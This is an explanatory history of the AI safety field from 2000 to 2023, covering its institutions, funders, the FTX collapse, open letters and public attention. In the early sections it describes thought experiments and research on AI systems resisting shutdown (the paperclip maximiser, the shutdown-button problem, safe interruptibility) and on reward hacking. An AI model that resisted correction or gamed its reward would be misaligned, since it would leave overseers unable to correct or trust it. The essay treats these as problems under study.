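# How AI safety researchers gained public influence, and what it cost them and their institutions

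## From a spare-time interest to a small profession, 2000–2021

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from systems much more capable than those in use when the work began. Its central technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. Many of the first people in the field took up the work because they regarded advanced AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

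The best-known illustration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose someone gives a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, the goal of making as many paperclips as it can. The system could make more of them by turning the Earth, including its people, into a paperclip factory. Its overseers would try to switch it off, and it would have a reason to stop them even though nobody programmed it to be hostile, because it can't make paperclips while it is off. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023), a history of the subject, considers an obvious fix, which is to ask for one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown. This fails because the system can never be wholly certain of its count. It can always raise its chance of success a little by counting again, so it would have a use for a planet-sized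 counting machine.

Two overlapping communities, rationalists and effective altruists, supplied many of the early recruits and much of the money. The rationalist community centers on LessWrong, a website where people discuss how to reason better and where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. The effective altruism movement tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It started with causes such as malaria nets and deworming, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts, and came to rank AI among its top concerns.

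In 2000 hardly anyone could have made a living from AI safety research. By 2021 a new graduate could apply to three AI companies, a few university centres and a handful of charities, although a professor might still tell them the subject was a waste of time.

### Mailing lists, donors and unpaid hours

The field's first organisation set out to build advanced AI. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, and its mission, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky was twenty and had been writing about superhuman AI since 1996. Over the next three years he came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and the institute's focus gradually shifted from building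 advanced AI to the dangers of doing so. Burden and colleagues could not establish when this change happened.

The conversation took place on SL4, a mailing list that opened in February 2000. The letters stand for Shock Level Four, from Yudkowsky's scale of how alarming a futurist idea is to someone unprepared for it. He wrote that a gap of four levels "can get you burned at the stake". In 2002 the institute appointed a volunteer coordinator and opened a separate list for volunteers.

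Money was scarce and came from few people. For *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a LessWrong reader who was deciding whether to donate went through the institute's tax filings. The institute supported Yudkowsky with research grants until 2005 and paid him a salary from 2006. The 2009 filing shows $95,000, but Yudkowsky explained that the payroll company had included an extra month's pay, so a normal year's salary was about $88,000. The reader thought he could have earned a fair amount more as a software developer. In 2007 three donors gave a total of $323,000, including $125,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. In 2009 the institute lost $118,803 to theft, and its reserves would not have covered a year's spending. The reader advised the institute to move to a cheaper part of the world, since research fellows would probably have to work for less than the market rate or for nothing.

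The field drew recruits from blogs. The economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, Yudkowsky wrote for it, and in February 2009 he used his posts there as the initial content for LessWrong. That year the institute called LessWrong a key venue for recruitment because many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there. In 2010 Yudkowsky began to publish *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a book-length fan fiction, and Timelines credits it with introducing several of the larger donors to the institute. According to Transformer, many of today's prominent researchers also name his writings, including the fan fiction, as a reason they joined the field.

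Oxford offered respectability but not much more money. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) there in 2005, for an initial term of three years. The first funds came from James Martin, whose gift had also set up the university school that housed it. In the insider history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) puts that support at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. He counts three early research staff besides the director. The researchers felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise as scholarly, and they took on less relevant work, partly to pay the bills. Their first major project was a European Union study of the ethics of human enhancement.

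AI was one of several concerns at FHI, and it became a main one almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew into a book of its own. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers. People outside that small circle still had to volunteer, find a patron, or earn a living elsewhere and read LessWrong in their spare time.

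The Singularity Institute, meanwhile, was trying to become more like a research institute. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, had looked at it closely. In 2011 GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky discussed the institute with Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and one of the institute's donors. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined their first phone call. In May 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, sold its annual conference to another organisation and shifted its focus from public outreach to mathematics. In January 2013 he renamed the institute the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

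One result from this period, by Nate Soares and co-authors, illustrates the work. It concerns a machine with a button that shuts it down. Its designers assign a value, in whatever units the machine maximises, to the outcome in which a human presses the button. If the value is too low, the machine does better by keeping people away from the button. If it is too high, the machine does better by provoking them to press it. If the value makes the machine exactly indifferent, Burden and colleagues explain, the machine has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. Researchers call a system corrigible if its overseers can easily correct it, and nobody knew how to build one. They could work on the problem with a whiteboard and hardly any computing power, which suited a poor institute. Machine-learning laboratories mostly ignored the problem, which had little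 to do with what they were building.

### What the academics made of it

David Krueger, now a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, believes he was the second person to enter the field of AI largely out of worry about human extinction. He tells the story in *Diary of a Doomer*, a series of posts on LessWrong. In late 2012, when he was giving up on a career in music, he took Geoffrey Hinton's online course on deep learning, a method in which many-layered neural networks learn from data how to represent the world. He had thought science-fiction AI was at least a century away, but after the course he thought it was a couple of decades away.

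Krueger joined the deep-learning group at Montreal as a master's student in 2013. He expected to find that the experts there had good reasons not to worry, were looking forward to humanity's replacement, or had not really thought about it. Most had not really thought about it. When a fellow student asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger replied that it would "eat the earth", and the others at the table looked at him as though he were mad.

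Krueger is a partisan who wrote this account more than ten years later, and he admits that he does not remember the conversation well. But others describe similar attitudes. Sandberg recalls that many of FHI's topics once met with "sneers of derision". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics felt as suspicious as they would of someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

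Some of the resistance was reasonable. Martin Rees, who had written a book on threats to human survival, placed the best-known people predicting runaway machine intelligence at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe", and compared their belief to the Christian belief in the Rapture. Burden and colleagues, who take the risk seriously, call this scepticism perfectly reasonable because the ideas he was judging had neither a formal framework nor observations to support them. The claims also came largely from outside universities, and much of the argument for them was on blogs.

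Timing made things worse, because deep learning's leaders had only just started to win after years as underdogs. In the second part of the *Diary*, Krueger describes Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three researchers most closely associated with the method, all playing the danger down, and he suggests that acknowledging it would have spoiled their triumph. That motive is hard to prove from outside, and the three had a plainer reason for doubt, since their systems were still at the stage of labelling photographs and producing rambling text.

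Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, spoke about loss of control on a conference panel in 2013. But Krueger's colleagues dismissed him as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", their label for approaches that predate machine learning.

### From a book to a salary

Bostrom's chapter grew into a book, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. It collects the arguments of the previous decade, which Burden and colleagues reduce, with some loss of nuance, to a short chain of reasoning. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a machine would not become kinder just by becoming more intelligent. Very different goals require the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. If a sudden jump in ability then lets one system dominate everyone else, almost any carelessly chosen goal ends in catastrophe.

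By Krueger's account, the book annoyed most AI researchers, who saw it as ignorant speculation that newspapers were repeating in simplified form. He thinks they engaged with the subject only because they felt obliged to defend themselves in public. A student with Krueger's worries now had colleagues who already held an opinion on the subject, though the book did not directly create any jobs. It had a larger effect on FHI, where Sandberg reports that funding rose substantially after the book's success. It is uncertain how much of the later growth to credit to the book, because deep learning was advancing at the same time and Russell, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were all speaking publicly about the danger by the end of 2014.

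The Future of Life Institute, a charity whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark, brought people worried about AI together with people building it at a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The programme, preserved in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), shows how different the group was from the one on SL4. The organising committee included the three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought the year before, along with Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Russell. There was no press, and nobody could share another person's remarks without permission. Sunday afternoon's session was about whether an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, was science or fiction. Bostrom and Musk spoke, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind.

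An open letter followed, calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Its signatories included DeepMind's founders and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Kumar (2015) reports in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that Musk named those signatures as his reason for giving $10 million. The funder Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. In July 2015 the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and awarded them about $7 million, or roughly $190,000 a project for up to three years. In an interview carried by Malay Mail (2015), Tegmark said that all the investment until then had gone into making systems more intelligent.

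A professor with a safety idea could now apply for money to pay a student to work on it, and one applicant in eight succeeded. The number of applications may show that many researchers had been waiting for such money, or only that academics tend to apply for any grant available. The winning projects ranged from MIRI's work on superintelligent systems to studies of AI's economic effects and human control over weapons, and some of them would have found support in established fields anyway. The money mattered a good deal to the few institutions already devoted to the long-term question. FHI had begun the previous decade with three salaried researchers. Oxford and Cambridge now shared a £1 million grant, which, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), would make FHI the largest institute in the world working on the prospect of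 smarter-than-human machines.

Opinion in the laboratories changed more slowly than funding. Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, went on Radio Canada to play down the concerns and sent his research group the recording, along with an article critical of the open letter. Krueger replied with a long email, which he reprints in the first part of the *Diary*. It is better evidence than his memory of conversations because he wrote it at the time. He complained that the institute's research priorities lacked urgency, probably on purpose, to win wider support. He also wrote that political change mattered even more than research, since competition would push companies and nations to use powerful AI whatever the long-term danger. The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger remembers Bengio arguing in person that whales have bigger brains than people and are not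 superintelligent. Bengio soon softened, and came to think it was probably good for a few people to think about the problem while everyone else worked on more pressing ones.

What those few people still lacked was a problem that an ordinary machine-learning researcher would recognise as one. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, offered five. Their running example is a robot that cleans offices:

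- It might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer. This is the problem of side effects.
- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision. Researchers call this reward hacking.
- Its owners cannot check every decision, so it has to learn from occasional feedback which stray objects are rubbish and which are somebody's phone. This is scalable oversight.
- It should try out new ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, which is the problem of safe exploration.
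- What it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor, a case of distributional shift.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) was written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Its list of problems does not include a superintelligence that turns planets into paperclips. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that the researchers wanted to ground it in real machine-learning research. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper a milestone.

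A doctoral student could now take one of the five problems to a supervisor who had no interest in extinction, build a small simulated world in which the failure occurs, test a remedy and send the result to a leading conference. Such conferences had begun to hold workshops on AI safety. FHI's staff had also started to publish at AI conferences, stung by practitioners who doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. One result was a 2016 paper by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind on interrupting a learning machine, which solved a more modest problem related to the shutdown-button problem. A robot that loses reward whenever someone stops it may learn to avoid being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong formally defined a system that does not learn this, and proved that some common learning methods already meet the definition or need only a small change to do so.

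Krueger calls this the era of the respectful response. When strangers at conferences asked what he worked on, he would say he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would say that was cool and mention computer vision. In the second part of the *Diary*, he writes that he felt as though people were treating him like a member of a cult and politely changing the subject. Andrew Ng, another leader in deep learning, had compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

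### Companies and patrons

Universities created few posts for AI safety researchers, though Russell gave students one more place to train when he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley in 2016. Companies made better offers. Transformer describes DeepMind in the early 2010s as a home for people who wanted to build highly intelligent AI for humanity's benefit, with more resources, research time and prestige than a university could give them. Its founders had known people worried about AI for years, and one of them, Demis Hassabis, had presented at FHI's first conference on AI in 2011.

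Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015. Krueger remembers it as a nonprofit focused on AI safety, while eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems*, from June 2016, described it as "a nonprofit company focused on AI research". People who joined for the safety focus found themselves in an organisation that also focused on AI research more generally. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he was relatively well insulated, and that even as the commercial side grew there was room for research with no obvious product use.

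Both companies formed safety teams, and in 2017 the two worked together on a method that would become important. It was meant for tasks that are easy to judge but hard to specify, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. The researchers showed people pairs of short clips and asked which was closer to what they wanted. A second program learned to predict those choices, and the robot learned from its predictions, so no one had to define a good backflip. The weakness is that the robot learns to do what the program predicts people will approve of, which is different from learning what people want. When Krueger worked on a research agenda for such methods, he insisted on stating in it how little they did to make a system trustworthy.

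Open Philanthropy, created by GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, became the main funder for researchers who did not want to work for a company. Its AI grants were larger than any the field had seen. FHI received £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, which came from the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. MIRI, which GiveWell had declined to recommend in 2012, had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

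Much of this money was not tied to a specific project, which mattered as much to a newcomer as the amount. FHI used it to open a programme in 2018 that gave young researchers two years at the institute, and to pay for doctoral scholarships at Oxford. It also expanded beyond technical research. Allan Dafoe set up a team on AI governance in 2017, on the view that after one person invents a safety technique, someone else has to get it adopted. This opened the work to political scientists and lawyers. At its peak FHI had around 40 staff.

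The money also funded criticism, which was better than the argument about whales. Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems* who worked at OpenAI, disputed the assumption of a sudden jump. He argued that when many people are trying to build something, a slightly worse version usually comes first. Ben Garfinkel, who was at FHI, disputed the inference from "most possible designs" to "the design we will get". He pointed out that most ways of arranging an aeroplane's windows leave some of them open, but engineers do not pick arrangements at random. Burden and colleagues judge that the case for existential risk remained plausible despite these objections, though it no longer depended on a sudden jump.

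Oxford's philosophy faculty had little capacity to handle hiring, and in 2020 it froze hiring and fundraising at FHI, so a large part of the 2018 grant went unspent. Sandberg reports that it once took 308 emails to get a small approved grant into the institute's account. He wrote this after the faculty closed the institute in April 2024, and his account is that of an aggrieved party. The governance team left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. At the start of the 2020s, people seeking stable jobs in AI safety had good reason to look outside the universities.

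In 2021 a group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who led it, and Chris Olah, another founder, had co-written *Concrete Problems*. At OpenAI and DeepMind, safety researchers worked on one team among many. Anthropic's founders gave safety as the reason for the company's existence, so applicants who cared about little else no longer had to play that down. But Anthropic also trained large models, so its safety staff worked beside people doing capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more powerful. People in the field still argue over whether safety staff should have accepted that arrangement.

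### Still nascent

Outsiders who surveyed the field that year were not very impressed. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) compared AI safety with research on fairness in machine learning and on human control of robots, and called it "still a nascent research community". AI safety had regular workshops at the big AI conferences but no conference of its own, while fairness researchers had founded theirs in 2017. The paper also criticised the field's view of society as narrow, confined to catastrophes that threaten human survival and too reliant on thought experiments about paperclips. A companion paper, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021), noted continuing debate over whether and when the field's concerns would come true. These were not hostile assessments, since one researcher who co-wrote both papers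 worked at Russell's centre in Berkeley.

Students took an interest in alignment before their professors did. Krueger recalls that around this time, half a dozen people at every AI conference would tell him they wanted to work on alignment but their professor called it a waste of time. He had seen the same thing in the early days of deep learning. In 2009, as a neuroscience student, he sat through a five-minute lecture on neural networks that ended with the conventional wisdom that they don't work. The comparison favors his side, since professors are often right about what wastes a student's time.

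Large language models did more than argument to change the professors' minds. From 2020, systems such as OpenAI's GPT-3 were capable of many things that they did not reliably do when asked. Fixing this was an alignment problem, and a commercially valuable one, so researchers who had ignored alignment wanted to learn about it. Krueger says most of these newcomers did not seriously engage with the worry about extinction that had motivated the field's founders.

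## New money and sudden public attention, 2022–2023

In February 2022 the field gained a second rich patron. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, financed the Future Fund, which made grants to improve humanity's long-term prospects. On 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy amid allegations of fraud, and AI safety researchers lost a major donor. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use for free, and by the following spring newspapers were printing arguments that had previously appeared mostly on LessWrong.

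### Nine months of the Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund planned to spend at least $100 million in its first year and perhaps as much as $1 billion (Fortune, 2022). By mid-June, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). AI received $20 million of that, less than pandemics and recovery from other catastrophes ($30 million) or the effective altruism movement ($34 million).

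The fund's favourite method was regranting, in which it gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to spend on projects they knew about. Staff checked each proposal mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually answered within 72 hours. When one regrantor found a law student about to join a firm, the fund took less than a day to approve a grant for biosecurity policy work. Many of the AI grants were small, such as $37,500 for one person's safety research, or between $3,000 and $20,000 for a student's summer project. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $1.5 million to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators.

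The fund had less success with outsiders. Its staff had hoped that people who had founded technology companies would answer a public call for applications. The fund received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69. Most of the applications that interested the staff came from effective altruists or people already working on these problems, so the money mostly enlarged an existing network.

By 1 September the Future Fund had awarded $160 million across all its causes. After FTX collapsed, the New York Times counted more than $530 million that FTX and its associates had given or promised to over 70 AI organisations, a figure cited in *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*. But $500 million of that bought shares in Anthropic. The Future Fund's own money for AI safety came to about $30 million.

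The larger loss was expected funding that nobody had promised yet. Open Philanthropy had predicted that the Future Fund would eventually grant tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Berger (2024), calls that forecast very wrong in hindsight and says the collapse cut the foundation's estimate of future funding in the area by more than half.

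### Letters from the lawyers

Some grantees had made plans around money that never arrived. Others had received money they might have to return, because the estate of a bankrupt company can try to recover gifts made before it failed. FTX's lawyers listed over 1,200 charitable donations and worked down from the largest. By 2024 they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits, in many fields, without going to court. *FTX Examiner Report*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes that figure to a court-appointed examiner. The post also mentions many people with grants under $50,000 who had received letters asking for the money, and urges readers to assume that FTX's lawyers would see their comments.

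Bigger organisations negotiated with the FTX estate. The British arm of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, returned $4,246,503, according to an official account that *Habryka's Quick takes* reproduces and partly disputes. DailyCoin's *FTX Subpoenas AI Firm Over $6.5M Pre-Collapse Investment* reports that in October 2023 the estate went to court for details of $6.5 million that FTX had paid the Center for AI Safety in 2022. The centre, a San Francisco nonprofit, was by then famous for a statement on human extinction.

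FTX's estate also owned the Anthropic shares, so the AI boom that alarmed the field was helping to repay FTX's creditors. In a court filing that the American Bankruptcy Institute quotes, FTX attributed a significant rise in the shares' value to "the increased interest in AI and large language models".

Open Philanthropy could not simply take over the grants. Its available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because of the price of Meta shares, and in November it paused most new commitments to what it called longtermist work, which aims to benefit the far future and includes AI safety. Karnofsky (2023), in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, explained how the foundation then set a new standard. Staff ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX's donors, by asking which of any two they would make if they could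 make only one. They divided the list into tiers and chose a cut-off by comparing the cost of each option with what the foundation could afford to spend each year. About 40% of the foundation's own longtermist money had gone to grants that would still pass outright, and about another 30% to grants that would now pass only under certain conditions.

Karnofsky insisted that the remaining grants had not been bad. Several grantees replied that they would be happy for the foundation to publish their tiers. Someone from the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high-school students that had received $5 million from the Future Fund, made the same offer and then withdrew it, expecting people to draw all kinds of wrong conclusions.

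Open Philanthropy remained interested in the field even as it raised its bar for funding. Where they lack better data, its staff assume that a 1% drop in a field's funding makes the next dollar about 1% more valuable. On that assumption, the loss of more than half the expected funding more than doubled the value of the next dollar. Berger gives this as one reason for expanding the work on catastrophic risks, though without the "rashness and profligacy" of the FTX era. Open Philanthropy also provided $753,162 to help people change careers after their projects ended.

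### ChatGPT and the pause letter

According to Halpern's *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet* (2023), ChatGPT had a million users within five days and a hundred million monthly users within two months. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic soon released their own language models or products. Anyone who doubted that machines could hold a conversation could now try one at home. Matteo Wong of The Atlantic writes in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) that people worried about an AI catastrophe "went mainstream practically overnight".

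The first large public appeal came on 28 March 2023, in an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. The institute's 2015 open letter had called only for more research, but this time the signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. The signatories replied, "That point is now," in the passage reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). The demand was narrower than many headlines suggested. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to halt AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market.

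The first 1,100 signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, according to Fortune (2023). Bengio also signed, as his institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The early list also contained forged signatures, including those of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and the Future of Life Institute had to start verifying names. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, which made it easy to present the letter as Musk's campaign. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* page gives a final count of 31,810 signatures.

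No leading company paused, but the organisers turned a deliberate slowdown into a proposal that newspapers could report and officials could be asked about. They returned to the idea in 2025 with a letter against superintelligence that drew over 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

### Yudkowsky in TIME

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter calling for a six-month moratorium. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published by TIME on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that the moratorium would be better than none, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He thought the important question was what happens after AI becomes smarter than people, and he expected that everyone, including children, would die.

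Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing only for himself and without collecting signatures, wanted governments to shut down all the large computing clusters on which companies train their most powerful models. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* argues that countries would have to enforce the ban against those outside it, by air strike if necessary. It also says nuclear powers would have to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. Yudkowsky argued that people hearing about the problem for the first time deserved to be told honestly what stopping it would take. Futurism summarised his solution as shutting everything down "by any means necessary".

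*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* came up at a White House press briefing, and readers discussed it on the Effective Altruism Forum. One compared a clip of the briefing to a scene from *Don't Look Up*, a film in which officials and journalists laugh off a comet that is about to hit the Earth. Another thought things were going at least a bit better than Yudkowsky had expected a month before. A third was appalled that a prominent member of the community was asking governments to commit in advance to military strikes, even against nuclear powers, and thought it was time to take seriously the warnings against crude calculations that justify "crazy-sounding stuff". The subject was sensitive because Bankman-Fried had been disgraced less than five months earlier.

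These comments from one forum are too few to establish what most of the field thought, but they do show that its members disagreed about the downsides of public attention. Yudkowsky had stated his view in full, and anyone who now raised AI risk with an official risked having to answer for his remarks about air strikes.

### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, then 75, had resigned from Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had not signed the pause letter or a second open letter that spring because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public while he still had the job (Metz, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*). He told the paper that a part of him regretted his life's work. He mainly asked researchers to slow down until they better understood the risks, according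 to SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023).

Hinton's resignation from Google was a less dramatic break than it looked. He left partly because of his age, Brown reports for MIT's management school. He had also changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence, and AI models had improved faster than he had expected. He was not exposing misconduct, and he soon added on Twitter that Google had acted responsibly, a remark included in *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*.

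Famous people, including Noam Chomsky and the 99-year-old Henry Kissinger, had been warning about AI for weeks, but Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) observed that warnings from insiders were attracting particular attention. The political effect is harder to find. Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) compares Geoffrey Hinton's exit from Google with later exits and argues that it came too early to change much. In May 2023 most people were still astonished by AI and nobody was campaigning against data centres, so Hinton's warning "had to work entirely on its own persuasive merits". That seems right about mass politics, but officials moved sooner, and some were about to give AI safety researchers government posts.

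### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety took a different approach from the pause letter. In a 22-word statement on 30 May, it wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the centre kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and it wanted to "open up discussion".

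The statement contained no policy, deadline or instruction to any company, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed, though neither had signed the pause letter. Hinton and Bengio also signed. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists philosophers, economists, physicists and pandemic scientists among them.

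One member of the community, commenting on *Statement on AI Extinction*, was heartened that its signatories included the philosopher David Chalmers, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang. The commenter had signed the pause letter but preferred the statement in some ways, because its short list of public figures was easier to verify and its single claim was harder to sidetrack.

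Berger credits the statement with headlines across the globe and lists the official steps that followed in 2023 and early 2024, including an American executive order, a British summit and new government institutes. Open Philanthropy funded the centre, so he had an interest in crediting the statement, but he does not claim that it caused those steps. Causation would be difficult to show, since ministers were already reading about ChatGPT every day. The clearest change was that an official who mentioned extinction after 30 May was repeating the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, when a year earlier the same official would have been repeating a blog.

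### What two signatures were worth

By 2023 the field had plenty of arguments but little standing among scientists. Hinton and Bengio gave it some credibility. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with LeCun, and had done as much as anyone to create the methods behind ChatGPT. *Can Humanity Survive AI* describes Hinton as the most cited living scientist.

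It also helped that both had once played the danger down. Ministers and journalists who could not judge the argument could see that two eminent opponents now accepted it. By 2023 Bengio was warning that human-level AI systems might improve themselves and become, in effect, a new and more intelligent species. He feared that they could drive humanity to extinction, as people have done to hundreds of other species, mostly without meaning to.

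The endorsements are weaker as evidence about extinction. Neither man had run an experiment that settled the matter, and skill at building neural networks does not guarantee skill at predicting what societies will do with them. LeCun, who had won the same award and had much the same expertise, was unconvinced. Still, the conversions refuted the common objection that nobody who really understood the technology was worried. Both men were still explaining their worries more than two years later, in the interviews behind *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

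### Present harms and free advertising

Some of the sharpest criticism of the pause letter came from researchers whose work it cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Their reply was published on 31 March by Gebru's institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and steered the discussion towards imaginary digital minds. They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing the exploitation of workers.

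Mitchell, who had overseen research on ethical AI at Google, made the point more personally in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. She meant harms such as racist and sexist bias in systems already in use. She also complained that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", a fair criticism of a proposal that companies were supposed to follow.

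Talk of extinction may well distract legislators from problems like bias in hiring software if they have time for only one AI problem, but if they had been ignoring AI altogether, a scare might get them to consider both. In the spring of 2023 the two camps argued about this mostly from principle. The pause letter's signatories had asked about propaganda and lost jobs as well as superhuman minds, though the remedy they chose, a halt to training larger models, would have done nothing about systems already in use.

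The Future of Life Institute gave a more practical answer that October. It joined Encode Justice, a youth organisation, in publishing a letter subtitled *On Addressing Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats*, which proposed three American policies to address current and future harms together. Some measures can serve both purposes. Mandatory outside testing of a model, for instance, could reveal bias as well as dangerous abilities. But the letter could not resolve the disagreement over which problems should come first when money or political time is short.

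The other complaint was that the warnings were good for business, because a company whose chief executive says its technology might end the world is also telling investors that the technology is extremely powerful. On the day the Center for AI Safety released its statement, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy. In March, the newspaper had already described a "science fiction-infused marketing frenzy" around ChatGPT. The title of New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* summarizes the argument.

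The suspicion that the warnings were advertising is most plausible for the executives. Altman and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that required nothing of their companies, after declining to sign a letter that would have had them pause development for six months. The suspicion is much less plausible for the others. Hinton had just left his post at Google, Bengio ran an academic institute, and Yudkowsky had been making the same case since long before there was a product to sell. A warning can also be sincere and still work as advertising, so we cannot judge whether it was true from the motives of the people who gave it.

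### Suddenly believed

Public attention brought curiosity about the researchers themselves. An essay in New Lines Magazine described a community in which speculation about future machines had reportedly given some members nightmares and nervous breakdowns, and whose best-known writer had written 122 chapters of Harry Potter fan fiction. The essay added that if belonging to a niche online community disqualified serious thinkers, "academia would collapse overnight". Even so, researchers who had spent years trying to sound respectable now had to expect questions about the fan fiction.

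Funders also came under scrutiny. Berger admits that the public interest surprised Open Philanthropy, although the technical progress did not. Because the foundation had funded AI safety work since 2015, many of the experts whom policymakers now consulted were its grantees, and some people suggested that it had undue influence on the debate. Berger calls the scepticism understandable and says he would like other donors to join in. He adds that the grantees disagree profoundly about how likely a catastrophe is. Their disagreement is a reasonable answer to the charge of a party line, but one foundation still had a great deal of say over who could afford to take part.

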